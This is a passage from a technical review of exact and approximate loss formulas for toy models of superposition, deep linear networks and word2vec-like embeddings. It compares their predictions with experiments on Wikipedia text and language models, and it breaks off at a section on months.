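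$$I=\frac{2p}{4-5p}$$

At $p=0.1$, the second feature is worth storing if it is at least 6% as important as the first. At $p=0.5$, it must be at least 67% as important. The best configuration changes abruptly at this threshold because the two loss curves cross there. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found abrupt changes in trained models too.

Without the independence assumption, each feature is still active with probability $p$ and uniform when active, but both are active together with probability $q$. The loss for opposite directions is now $q/3$, while the loss from leaving one feature out does not change. Correlation also makes a third arrangement attractive, in which both features point in the same direction, with weights $1/\sqrt2$, and both outputs equal the average of the two inputs. Its loss is $p/3-q/4$.

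| Configuration | Expected loss | $p=0.1$, independent ($q=0.01$) | $p=0.1$, always active together ($q=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | $q/3$ | 0.0033 | 0.0333 |
| One feature stored, mean output for the other | $p/3-p^2/4$ | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| Same direction | $p/3-q/4$ | 0.0308 | 0.0083 |

Opposite directions go from best to worst, although each feature has the same marginal distribution in both columns. Opposite directions beat a common direction as long as $q/p<4/7$, where $q/p$ is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. For independent features, this probability is $p$, which is why the same threshold appeared before. Rarity alone is therefore not enough for this kind of superposition. Two words that each occur in 1% of documents should be assigned opposite directions if they occur in different documents, but not if they always occur in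 the same ones.

Elhage and colleagues found similar behaviour with more features. Features that were always active together ended up at right angles if there was enough room, and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, they merged into a single direction. In one experiment, they trained the model on three such pairs in two dimensions. All six features kept separate directions when $p$ was about 0.05 or less, but every pair had merged when $p$ was between about 0.25 and 0.5. They said they were far from a comprehensive theory of features that are correlated or differ in frequency.

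### An exact formula for very sparse inputs

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived an exact loss expression for the limit of very rare features. In their version, every input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Every average is then an integral over a single number. For example, if two directions have a positive dot product $a$ and the bias $b$ lies between $-a$ and 0, the interference costs

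$$\int_0^1\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)^2\,dx=\frac{(a+b)^3}{3a}$$

The full formula adds up terms like this one, with different cases for different signs of the dot products and biases. It holds for any number of features and dimensions, but it assumes that no two features are ever active together, which is an even stronger assumption than independence. This excludes the co-occurrence that reversed the order in the table.

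For two hidden dimensions, Chen and colleagues proved that various regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. With six features, a square reproduces four perfectly and leaves out two, so its loss is about 0.111. A pentagon has a loss of 0.0687, of which 0.0556 comes from the one feature it leaves out. A hexagon represents all six and has the lowest loss of the three, 0.0482, despite interference between neighbouring features.

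They used these values to predict two kinds of phase transition. One concerns Bayesian learning, in which one asks how probable different weights are, given $n$ training examples. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models such as neural networks, approximates the score of each type of solution by

$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

plus a constant, and the type with the lowest score is the most probable. The number $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the solution. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, so the pentagon can win when there are few examples and the hexagon wins when there are many. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior distribution, they found the switch between 600 and 700.

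The other kind occurs during ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent. The loss stayed on plateaus for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the heights of the plateaus matched the calculated losses of the critical points. But Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon's loss is lower. They suggest that this step might just be very improbable. The formula alone was therefore not enough to predict where training would end.

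Exact formulas become unwieldy once several features can be active together, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved upper and lower bounds instead. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as $t^3$, and left out the bias. They bounded how far the loss can fall below that of a model that always outputs zero. For $m$ dimensions and no superposition, the largest reduction is proportional to $pm$, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is active. With the cubic function and at least $m^3$ features, superposition can raise this to the order of $pm^3$ if $p$ is below about $1/m^3$. For ten dimensions, the reduction can be about a hundred times larger, ignoring constant factors, if each feature is active in fewer than about one in a thousand inputs.

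All but one of these results assume independent features. The exception is the upper bound on the saving from superposition. If the feature strengths follow a Gaussian or similar distribution, the saving is at most a constant times $m$, regardless of which features tend to be active together. The proof that superposition saves anything still requires independence.

### Correlated features from real text

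Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the ReLU autoencoder but replaced the artificial inputs with lists of words from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each input has a 1 for every word that appears in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and a 0 for the rest. The features are still known, because each is a word, but their correlations come from the text.

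With independent features, interference carries no information about whether a feature is active, so the model does best to suppress it. In real text, interference can be informative. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" increases the output for "Christmas", which often appears in the same passage. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

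They demonstrated it with words related to the Beatles. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the model barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the model explained more than half of the variance of this word and of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in similar passages without the word.

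Constructive interference also changes the geometry. With 200 hidden dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters of related words, and in a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle. The original model instead produced regular polygons, in which features spread out to keep their overlaps small. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They attribute this to the size of the weights, since storing $n$ features separately and filtering out the interference requires a sum of squared weights of about $n$, while projecting the data onto its $m$ strongest principal components requires only $m$.

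The original account of superposition still applies to many words. Prieto and colleagues tested which words a purely linear decoder could recover from the hidden layer of a model with 800 dimensions, counting a word as recovered if the decoder explained half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words passed, so they did not need a ReLU. Another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder, as in the original account. The counts depend on the threshold, but the two mechanisms clearly coexist.

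Using real text meant giving up the exact loss expression. Means and covariances determine the best linear autoencoder but not the best ReLU one, so Prieto and colleagues had to train the ReLU version to find out what it would do. They say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, but their prediction from the linear case describes part of the nonlinear case.

Correlations between inputs cannot explain every geometric structure, either. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the relative direction of two US cities, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the inputs had no useful correlations. Yet a linear probe of the network explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to. This map of the cities must have come from the answers the network had to give, so the distribution of inputs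 alone would not have been enough to predict it.

### Unequal frequencies and model size

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, relaxed a different assumption by giving the features unequal frequencies, like those of words, but they still drew each feature independently. They studied how the loss falls as the number of hidden dimensions $m$ grows, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition.

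With little superposition, the model stores roughly the $m$ most frequent features and ignores the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, $\sum_{i>m}p_i$. If the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$, and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so the feature frequencies determine the scaling law. For $\alpha=1.2$, doubling the width $m$ reduces the loss by only 13%.

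With strong superposition, the model stores all features and the loss comes from their overlaps. A theorem on packing vectors limits how small these can be. Among $\nu$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair has a squared dot product of at least

$$\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}$$

which is close to $1/m$ if $\nu$ is much larger than $m$. For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions the bound is 0.00098, and in 2,000 dimensions it is 0.00048. The squared error grows with the squared overlap, so doubling the width should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues found this $1/m$ law for several very different frequency distributions. It failed only for steep ones, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, where the loss fell faster.

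If this is right, one can predict a scaling law without knowing the exact feature frequencies, which would remove part of the obstacle for real text. But the $1/m$ law is not an exact loss expression. Liu and colleagues support it with a geometric argument and simulations, and state that they have not solved the toy model.

Their experiments also suggest that the effect of weight decay depends on whether features are independent. Stronger weight decay reduced superposition in their model because the model stored fewer features. In the experiments on real text, weight decay brought back clusters of overlapping word vectors. This is probably because a model can represent correlated features with smaller weights by giving them similar directions, while independent features lack the shared structure this requires.

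### Which predictions hold in language models

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the model's last matrix, which turns hidden vectors into scores for the next token. The token vectors all have a substantial length, and they have to overlap because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Their mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$.

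The measurement is consistent with strong superposition, but it can't show that training arranged the vectors as in the toy model, because random vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$.

Liu and colleagues separately tested the prediction against the loss. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to $m^{-\alpha_m}$ and found $\alpha_m=0.91\pm0.04$. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred a value of $0.88\pm0.06$. Both are close to, but somewhat below, the predicted value of 1. However, wider language models are usually deeper too, so the exponent reflects both changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the loss due to limited depth probably falls at a similar rate. They also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, but their models provide no evidence in that range.

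The prediction that features spread out into regular shapes has held up less well. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their model. Prieto and colleagues point out that studies of real language models have found clusters of related features, as well as features for the months arranged in a circle. Their own experiments produce both patterns from correlated inputs.

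Thresholds such as $p=4/7$ are much harder to test. Testing them would require a list of the features in a language model and the rates at which they are active together, and Elhage and colleagues note that no such ground truth exists for real models. Sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activations into a larger number of features, can only estimate it. Interference does seem to matter in practice. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe it as a central problem in going from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining its circuits in general.

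## Using measured word-pair counts: word embedding models

Prieto and colleagues gave up the exact loss expression when they trained their autoencoder on real text. Word embedding models can be trained on real text without giving it up. A word embedding is a vector that represents a word, and word2vec, the best-known algorithm for learning such vectors, tends to give words that often occur near each other vectors with a large dot product. The only properties of a text that affect its loss are how often each word and each pair of words occur, which a computer can count. The remaining problem is to work out which vectors training produces, and the mathematics for this comes from deep linear networks.

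### Deep linear networks

A linear network with one hidden layer computes $W_2W_1x$. It can't represent anything that a single matrix couldn't, but it trains differently, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the path that training takes. With the squared error as the loss and very small steps, gradient descent follows the equations

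$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top\big(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\big),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=\big(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}\big)W_1^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_{xx}$ holds the correlations among the inputs, $\Sigma_{yx}$ holds those between outputs and inputs, and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The two correlation matrices are the sufficient statistics, as for any linear network with squared loss. The equations are nevertheless hard to solve in general because they contain products of the weights.

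Saxe and colleagues made them solvable with an assumption about the data and another about the starting weights. They assumed whitened inputs ($\Sigma_{xx}=I$). A singular value decomposition then splits $\Sigma_{yx}$ into modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with a strength $s$. They also assumed that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the directions of all other modes. Under these conditions the modes never interact. If $a$ is the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer and $b$ the weight from there to its output pattern, then

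$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab)$$

The product $u=ab$ measures how much of the mode the network reproduces, and training moves it towards $s$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, they remain equal, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s}{1+\big(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\big)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. This is the logistic curve, which has the shape of an S. While $u$ is tiny, it grows exponentially, but from such a low level that the loss hardly changes. Growth is fastest at $u=s/2$ and then slows down as the remaining error $s-u$ shrinks. The mode reaches half its final strength at

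$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\Big(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\Big)$$

Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to $s$. With $u_0=10^{-6}$, a mode of strength 1 reaches the halfway point at $6.9\tau$ and a mode of strength 0.5 at $13.1\tau$. The network therefore learns stronger modes first, and if the modes' strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. A network with too few hidden units for all the modes learns only the strongest ones. Training can slow down near other combinations of modes, but these are saddle points, so a small disturbance moves the weights away from them.

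The special starting weights did not matter much in simulations. Small random weights gave curves close to the formula, and a nonlinear network with tanh units also followed it reasonably well. Whitened inputs are a more serious restriction because they conflict with Zipf's law.

### The loss of word2vec

The usual version of word2vec takes pairs of words that occur within a few positions of each other in a corpus and mixes them with pairs drawn at random. It trains the word vectors to tell the two kinds apart. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair from the text consists of the words $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$. With one random pair for every real one, the loss is

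$$L=\sum_{i,j}\Big[P_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-z_{ij}}\big)+P_iP_j\log\big(1+e^{z_{ij}}\big)\Big],\qquad z_{ij}=w_i\cdot w'_j$$

The first term pushes up the dot product $z_{ij}$ for words that occur together, and the second pushes it down for random pairs. The algorithm keeps two vectors for each word, $w_i$ for when it is at the centre of a window and $w'_i$ for when it is a neighbour.

This is already an exact loss expression, and it requires no assumptions about language. It is also feasible to measure the probabilities by counting word pairs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs. A corpus of 2 billion words, with 32 neighbours for each word, gives about 640 observations per pair on average, though the counts are very uneven because word frequencies follow Zipf's law.

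Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), identified the dot products that minimize this loss. If each $z_{ij}$ could vary freely, one could set the derivative to zero for each pair separately, which gives

$$z_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Using $k$ random pairs for every real one subtracts the constant $\log k$ from the PMI. In this sense, word2vec is trained to factorize the PMI matrix into word vectors.

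But dot products of 200-dimensional vectors cannot reproduce an arbitrary matrix for 10,000 words, so word2vec finds only an approximation, and the formula doesn't determine which one. The matrix of the same rank with the smallest squared error is a poor guess, because the PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, and the squared error then depends mostly on very rare pairs. Levy and Goldberg found that a least-squares factorization of a modified PMI matrix did about as well as word2vec at judging word similarity but worse on analogies. They suspected this was because word2vec gives different pairs different weights.

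### An exact solution of an approximate loss

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approximated the loss itself instead of its minimum. For small $z$,

$$\log(1+e^{-z})\approx\log2-\frac z2+\frac{z^2}{8}$$

They put this into the loss and used a single vector for each word, so that $w'_i=w_i$. The result is quadratic in the dot products and therefore quartic in the weights. Completing the square for each pair gives, up to a constant,

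$$L\approx\frac18\sum_{i,j}\big(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\big)\big(w_i\cdot w_j-M^\star_{ij}\big)^2,\qquad M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\big(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\big)}$$

The matrix $M^\star$ is the normalized co-occurrence matrix. Each entry compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. It equals $M^\star_{ij}=2\tanh(\mathrm{PMI}_{ij}/2)$, so it lies between $-2$ and 2. $M^\star_{ij}$ and $\mathrm{PMI}_{ij}$ are almost equal for pairs that occur together about as often as they would by chance, but unlike PMI, $M^\star_{ij}$ is never infinite.

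| How often two words occur together, relative to chance | PMI | $M^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $-\infty$ | $-2$ |
| Half as often | $-0.69$ | $-0.67$ |
| As often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 times as often | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 100 times as often | 4.61 | 1.96 |

The factor $P_{ij}+P_iP_j$ still gives frequent pairs much more weight than rare ones, and no efficient general method exists for factorizing a matrix with arbitrary weights. Karkada and colleagues therefore made a further approximation by reweighting the pairs so that all of them count equally. Word2vec's own implementation also evens out the weights by skipping many occurrences of very frequent words, such as "the", so the approximation is less drastic than it may seem. Karkada and colleagues speculate that these adjustments do for text what whitening does for images.

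With equal weights, the loss becomes

$$L=\frac g4\,\big\|WW^\top-M^\star\big\|_F^2+\text{const.}$$

where row $i$ of $W$ is the vector $w_i$, $g$ is a constant, and the norm adds up the squares of all entries. The minimum of this expression is a standard result of linear algebra. Let $v_k$ be the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ and $\lambda_k$ its eigenvalues, in decreasing order. The best vectors with $d$ dimensions are

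$$w_i=\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\big)$$

up to a rotation of the whole space, which leaves every dot product unchanged. The formula requires the first $d$ eigenvalues to be non-negative. In the Wikipedia data, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were, far more than the 200 that the model used.

The solution is exact for the approximate loss, not for word2vec's own loss. The derivation does not guarantee that the two losses have nearby minima, so the evidence for this has to come from experiments. The formula also holds only when each word has a single vector. When each word has two, according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), the principal components of the word vectors depend on the absolute value of the matrix, $|M^\star|$, in which negative eigenvalues become positive.

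### The order of learning for two words

Training under this loss follows the same S-shaped curves as in a deep linear network. If $u_k$ is the strength with which the vectors reproduce eigenmode $k$, then, with time in suitable units,

$$\frac{du_k}{dt}=u_k(\lambda_k-u_k),\qquad \tau_k=\frac1{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{u_k(0)}$$

where $\tau_k$ is approximately the time at which the mode reaches half its final strength. Karkada and colleagues proved this for vectors that start out aligned with the eigenmodes. For small random vectors, they argue that the alignment happens early, while the vectors are still tiny, so that the path is the same in the limit of vanishing starting values. They have not yet proved that the terms left out of this argument stay small enough, but they conjecture that a rigorous proof is possible.

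A vocabulary of 10,000 words is too large to follow by hand, so consider just two words, such as "guitar" and "piano", with

$$M^\star=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An entry of 1 means that a word occurs near another copy of itself three times as often as expected by chance, and 0.6 means that the two words occur together 1.86 times as often as expected by chance. In a complete vocabulary some pairs would have to occur less often than chance, so it is best to think of these two as rare words that have little association with the rest. The eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1.6, represents what the words have in common, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0.4, represents the difference between them.

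If the logarithms were equal, the model would learn the common part in exactly a quarter of the time. With starting values of $10^{-6}$, the times are $\ln(1.6\times10^6)/1.6=8.9$ and $\ln(0.4\times10^6)/0.4=32.2$, a ratio of 3.6. With starting values of $10^{-12}$, the ratio is 3.8.

Between these times, the two words have nearly the same vector, with a single coordinate of $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.894$. The model has learned that the words are related but not how they differ. The second mode then adds a coordinate of 0.447 for one word and $-0.447$ for the other. The dot product of the two vectors is now $0.8-0.2=0.6$ and each has a squared length of 1, matching $M^\star$. The first mode reduces the squared error from 2.72 to 0.16, where a one-dimensional model would remain, and the second reduces it to zero.

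### Comparison with word2vec on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues compared their solution with word2vec on three tests, using text from the November 2023 English Wikipedia. They kept the 1.58 million articles with at least 500 words, about 2 billion words in total, and used a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words and embeddings with 200 dimensions. In the Google analogy test, the model must supply the missing word in analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to ...". The other two tests, MEN and WordSim353, compare the model's ranking of word pairs by similarity with a human ranking.

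| Source of the word vectors | Google analogies | MEN (rank correlation) | WordSim353 (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Training on the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorization of $M^\star$ | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorization of PMI, with negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorization of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

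The direct factorization uses only the pair counts and the formula, and comes within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies. Factorizing the PMI matrix, which starts from the exact minimum of the original loss, does far worse. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to that loss being so flat and wide that gradient descent is still far from the unconstrained minimum after any realistic amount of time. Truncating the matrix to 200 dimensions afterwards doesn't make up for this, but an approximation of the loss can account for the limited number of dimensions from the start.

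Similar scores could still come from quite different vectors, so the principal components of the vectors are better evidence. These also matched closely, although a few changed places in the order. The words closest to the first component were common names such as "Michael" and "Scott", which suggests biographies. Those closest to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "located" and "adjacent". Component 11 of word2vec and component 10 of the approximate model were both about war. By the hundredth component, neither model had a recognisable theme. The strengths of the components during training also followed the predicted curves, even though the experiment used random batches, a finite learning rate and fairly large starting values.

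In a separate test on 41 million words of news and other American English, Karkada and colleagues added the two approximations one at a time. The quartic loss hardly changed the dynamics, except that it kept the weights from growing without limit late in training. The equal weighting separated the modes cleanly, whereas in ordinary word2vec they mix slightly as they grow.

These results are strong evidence that $M^\star$ contains nearly everything that determines what word2vec learns from Wikipedia. However, the vocabulary covered only 53% of the analogy pairs, and the word2vec runs in the main comparison used one random pair for every real one, whereas word2vec's inventors recommend about five for large corpora. Karkada and colleagues also did not test other embedding methods such as GloVe.

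### Why analogies become sums of vectors

The vectors of word2vec approximately satisfy "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen", although the loss has no term for analogies. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proved such relations, with explicit error terms, for vectors that factorize the PMI matrix. If $M^\star$ determines the vectors, the relations must come from the pattern of the counts.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proposed a simple distribution of word pairs with such a pattern. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or royal, which they write as $\alpha_i^k=+1$ or $-1$. They assume that every combination of attributes is a word and that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others. If both values of every attribute are equally common, this gives

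$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}=\prod_k\big(1+s_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k\big)$$

where $s_k$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly attribute $k$ affects which words occur together. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij}=c+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k,\qquad\gamma_k=\frac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

Apart from the constant $c$, which is the same for all pairs, this is the dot product of two vectors with coordinates $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha_i^k$ and $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha_j^k$. Each attribute has its own direction, so changing "male" to "female" shifts every word by the same amount. Analogies are therefore exact for any strengths $s_k$.

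The logarithm matters here. Without it, multiplying out the product also gives terms for combinations of attributes, and these don't respect analogies:

| | Male | Royal | Male × royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| man | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| woman | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| queen | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| king − man + woman | $-1$ | $+1$ | $+3$ |

The first two columns give "queen", but the last gives $+3$ instead of $-1$. The strength of a combination is the product of the strengths of its two attributes, so attributes with $s=0.9$ and $s=0.8$ produce a combination with $s=0.72$, which enters the word vectors before a separate attribute with $s=0.3$. The theory predicts that factorizing the raw ratios works less well than factorizing their logarithms, and Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. Since $M^\star$ is a compressed version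 of the PMI, analogies in its eigenmodes should be good but not exact.

The theory also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies still work after one removes from the corpus every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". With 8 attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the matrix. Just 256 of these entries, or 0.4%, belong to pairs that differ only in gender, and the others still contain the gender pattern. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding entries from the Wikipedia counts, accuracy barely fell. In their model, analogies also still worked after they added random noise and removed 85% of the words.

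This is good support for the mechanism but weaker support for the assumption of independent attributes. The comparisons with Wikipedia are mostly qualitative, and the attributes and their strengths come from the theory rather than from measurement. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as "bank", do not fit, and that some attributes may form a hierarchy.

Karkada and colleagues approached the same question from the other direction, starting from the eigenmodes of $M^\star$ for Wikipedia. They calculated the difference vectors for pairs such as "went" and "going". A few of the strongest modes accounted for most of what these differences had in common, and for these pairs many of those modes related to history or change over time. As the model learned more modes, the common part stood out more clearly from the variation between pairs at first, then less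 clearly. Accuracy often stayed high anyway, because the extra dimensions also moved competing words further away. The sum for "Tokyo" could become less accurate while "Tokyo" remained the nearest word.

### From word pairs to contexts and next tokens

A language model's last layer compares a vector for the whole context, rather than for a single word, with the vector of each token. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, turned this into a matrix factorization by assuming that the network is flexible enough to give every context any vector. Training then optimizes the context and token vectors together as free parameters, so the analysis can ignore the rest of the network.

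The matrix now has a row for each token and a column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the corpus and 0 otherwise. Zhao and Thrampoulidis subtract the mean of each column and call the result the data-sparsity matrix. As in the simpler case with fixed context vectors, the weights grow without limit, but the directions of the token and context vectors approach the singular vectors of a limiting matrix that depends only on the pattern of ones and zeros. Earlier work proved that the data-sparsity matrix is a good substitute for this limiting matrix in symmetric cases, and supported the same claim with experiments in others.

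They illustrated this with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", completed with plants or animals. The strongest mode separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Stronger modes also emerge earlier in training, as in deep linear networks. This part of the argument uses the squared error instead of the cross-entropy because it relies on the solution by Saxe and colleagues. The theory also assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, whereas real language models use far fewer dimensions.

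The larger difficulty is that long contexts almost never repeat. Take two columns of the data-sparsity matrix with $n_1$ and $n_2$ possible next tokens, of which $n_{12}$ are the same. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, their dot product is

$$n_{12}-\frac{n_1n_2}{V}$$

If $V=50{,}000$ and two contexts have ten continuations each, six of them in common, the dot product is 5.998, so the theory assigns them similar vectors. But suppose "Mary broke the" and "John smashed the" each occur once, the first followed by "vase" and the second by "plate". They have no continuation in common, so the dot product is $-0.00002$, and under the theory they are no more alike than two unrelated contexts.

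Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that the theory with free context vectors conflicts with what language models evidently learn. When every context has a single next token and all tokens are equally common, the theory predicts neural collapse, in which all contexts with the same next token have the same vector and contexts with different next tokens are equally far apart. To see what happens in such a case, Zhao et al. trained transformers on 800 short inputs. Each contained an identification number, a variety of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The correct answer was one of eight labels, such as "red circle", so the labels gave no reason to treat red circles and red squares as related.

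After about 30 passes through the data, however, the transformers gave more similar vectors to inputs that shared a colour or a shape. By 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened and the vectors were closer to the predicted collapse, especially in larger models. The free-vector theory describes the late stage but not the early one, because it doesn't account for the tokens that make up a context. Zhao and colleagues propose a modified version, which they call preliminary, that reproduces the early stage. Large language models don't pass through their training text thousands of times, so the early stage is probably more relevant to them.

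### Linear recursive feature machines

For some algorithms, a few measured statistics determine the whole course of training without any approximation of the loss. A linear recursive feature machine predicts $y$ as $ABx$, where $B$ reweights the directions of the input and $A$ comes from a linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. After each regression, the algorithm sets $B=(F^\top F+\epsilon I)^{1/4}$, where $F=AB$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This increases the relative weight of the input directions to which the prediction is most sensitive. The algorithm then repeats the regression with the new $B$.

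Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, note that every step of the algorithm depends on the data only through the matrices $\frac1n\sum xx^\top$ and $\frac1n\sum yx^\top$. Both can be computed in one pass through a corpus, and the algorithm can then run without using the text again.

To get an explicit formula for the path, Cheng and colleagues further assume that the inputs are whitened and that the outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, with only a few relevant directions. The weight of each direction then evolves separately. For example, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the weight of a relevant direction of strength 1 falls from 1 to 0.82 in the first step, then to 0.76, and eventually to about 0.71. The weight of an irrelevant direction drops to 0.1 in the first step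 and stays there. With $n$ samples of dimension $d$, the error in $B$ is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ with high probability, and it does not build up from step to step even though the algorithm reuses the same data.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the algorithm on real text to illustrate the features it learns. The two matrices are still sufficient for real text, but the assumptions behind the explicit path don't hold. Word counts are far from white, and nobody knows whether a few directions determine the next word. The algorithm doesn't train by gradient descent, so its connection to neural networks depends on a separate proposal that neural networks emphasize the same sensitive directions.

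### Why pair counts are not enough for a transformer

Each term in word2vec's loss involves two words, so computing the loss requires only the probabilities of word pairs. This is true of both the original loss and the approximate one, which is needed only to solve for the vectors. In a transformer, by contrast, attention combines information from all the tokens in the context before the model predicts the next one, so each term in the loss involves the whole context.

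For example, suppose a language has only two words, "a" and "b". The first corpus contains only the sentences "a a a", "a b b", "b a b" and "b b a", in equal numbers. The second contains all eight possible three-word sentences, also in equal numbers. In both corpora, every pair of positions contains each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. All pair counts therefore match chance, so $M^\star$ is zero and the formula gives both words a zero vector in either corpus.

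But in the first corpus, the third word is "a" if the first two words are the same and "b" if they differ. A transformer can learn this rule and reduce its loss on the third word to zero. In the second corpus, no model can get this loss below $\log2\approx0.693$ nats. Two corpora with identical pair counts can therefore have different optimal transformers, so no formula based on pair counts alone could give the exact loss of a transformer.

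Word2vec also has only one vector for each word, whereas a transformer can represent "bank" differently in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. Counting larger groups of words would capture more of how a word's meaning depends on context, but it is feasible only if the groups are still very short.

Pair counts may still explain part of what a transformer represents. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, which deals with months and places, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) both start from $M^\star$ and look for its structure in language models.

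## Using a symmetry of word-pair counts: months, years and places in language models

The word vectors of word2vec follow from the eigenvectors of the normalized co-occurrence matrix $M^\star$, which generally have to be computed numerically. For some groups of words, the counts follow a pattern simple enough to find the eigenvectors by hand. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) did this for months and historical years, and applied the same idea to US states with a numerical calculation. They wanted to explain three patterns that other researchers had already found in trained language models. The models represent the months on a circle and the years along a curve, and a linear probe can read the coordinates of places from their activations.

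### The twelve months

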